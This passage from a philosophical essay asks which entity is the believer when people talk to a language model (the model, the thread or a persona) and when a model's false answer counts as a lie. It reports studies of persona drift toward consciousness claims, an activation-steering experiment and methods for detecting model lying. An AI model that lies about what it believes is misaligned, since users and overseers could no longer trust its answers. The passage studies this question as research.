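According to Chalmers, whatever we talk to when we talk to a language model must have fairly coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and must last through a conversation. He rejects the model itself because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. He chooses the *thread*, a series of steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous one.

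A thread can pass from one model to another, and Beckmann and Butlin think this ends one mind and starts another. Their example is a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Researchers found that Claude, Anthropic's model, had the word "rabbit" active in its network before it began the second line, and wrote the line to end on that word. If a different model took over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", it would receive the text so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". So if a service switched models between two contradictory answers, Chalmers could say that one believer gave both, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that each came from a different believer.

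They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a *persona*, a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with its own beliefs and values. Companies train models to act as a helpful assistant, but other characters can emerge. Lu and colleagues (2026) monitored a model during a conversation that kept drawing its attention to its own experience. Its activations moved steadily away from those typical of the assistant, and it began claiming to be conscious.

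Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation of this kind with the model Qwen 3 32B. They kept the text the same but shifted the model's stored activations for its own earlier remarks by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. They asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. The contradiction was not random, and since the text was the same, it came from the model's inner state.

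There are two ways to identify a mind with a persona. On the first, the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of one conversation in which a single persona is active. The assistant that denies being conscious and the character that later claims to be conscious are then two minds that disagree. Neither mind contradicts itself, but the later character can draw on everything the assistant had in mind. People said the railway worker Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod passed through his brain, yet we usually suppose one man survived with a changed personality. Similarly, the instance could be one mind that survives a change of persona.

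On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation. The student and the father were presumably both talking to the helpful assistant persona. If so, the same mind told the student that whales have hair and the father that they don't.

Beckmann and Butlin notice that this view makes contradictory beliefs almost inevitable. Suppose two credible users tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. The persona will believe one thing in the first conversation and its negation in the second. They reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference in both cases. But a person who changes her mind can remember what she used to think, whereas the persona may never see the two conversations together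 and so have no opportunity to notice the conflict. On the disposition view, it could count as incoherent only because of what it would do if somebody showed it both.

It seems reasonable to let the answer depend on where the information came from. When two users give two instances different news, each instance responds sensibly to what it was told, and it isn't useful to call the result a contradiction. But both instances learned about whales from the same training. If the model tells the student one thing and the father another before either has offered any evidence, it is artificial to treat the instances as separate believers who happen to disagree. Smolin and Wilder's finding that beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the instance also suggests that neither is the right choice of believer in every case.

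### When is a false answer a lie?

Suppose the father finds out about whales and accuses the model of lying. Hofweber and colleagues adopt the usual definition of lying, which is asserting something contrary to what one believes. If the model has no beliefs, it can mislead him but can't lie to him.

If the system does have beliefs, the charge depends on which entity gave the answer. The father might cite the student's conversation as proof that the model knew better. That would be relevant if the believer were the model or the assistant persona. If each instance is a separate believer, the conversation shows only that another instance knew better, and the instance that answered the father may have honestly accepted what he said. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, a test of lying in AI systems, assumes that models have beliefs a tester can elicit. A tester who elicits the belief in one conversation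 and finds the false statement in another must also assume that the same believer held the belief and made the statement.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their credence formula can't detect lying, because it takes a model's answers at face value. If a model consistently lied that whales have no hair, the formula would assign it a low credence that they do. A probe might do better, but Farquhar and colleagues expect any such method to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. A probe that registers "hair" while the model says "no hair" might have found only what the model expects a biologist to say.

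The best place to look for a lie is the conversation in which the father got his answer. Researchers could copy it many times and ask for a museum label in one copy, a bet in another and advice for a marine biologist in a third. All the copies would share the model, the persona and every word up to the disputed answer. If most of them went on to rely on whales having hair, the father would have a good case that whichever of the candidates he had been talking to had lied.
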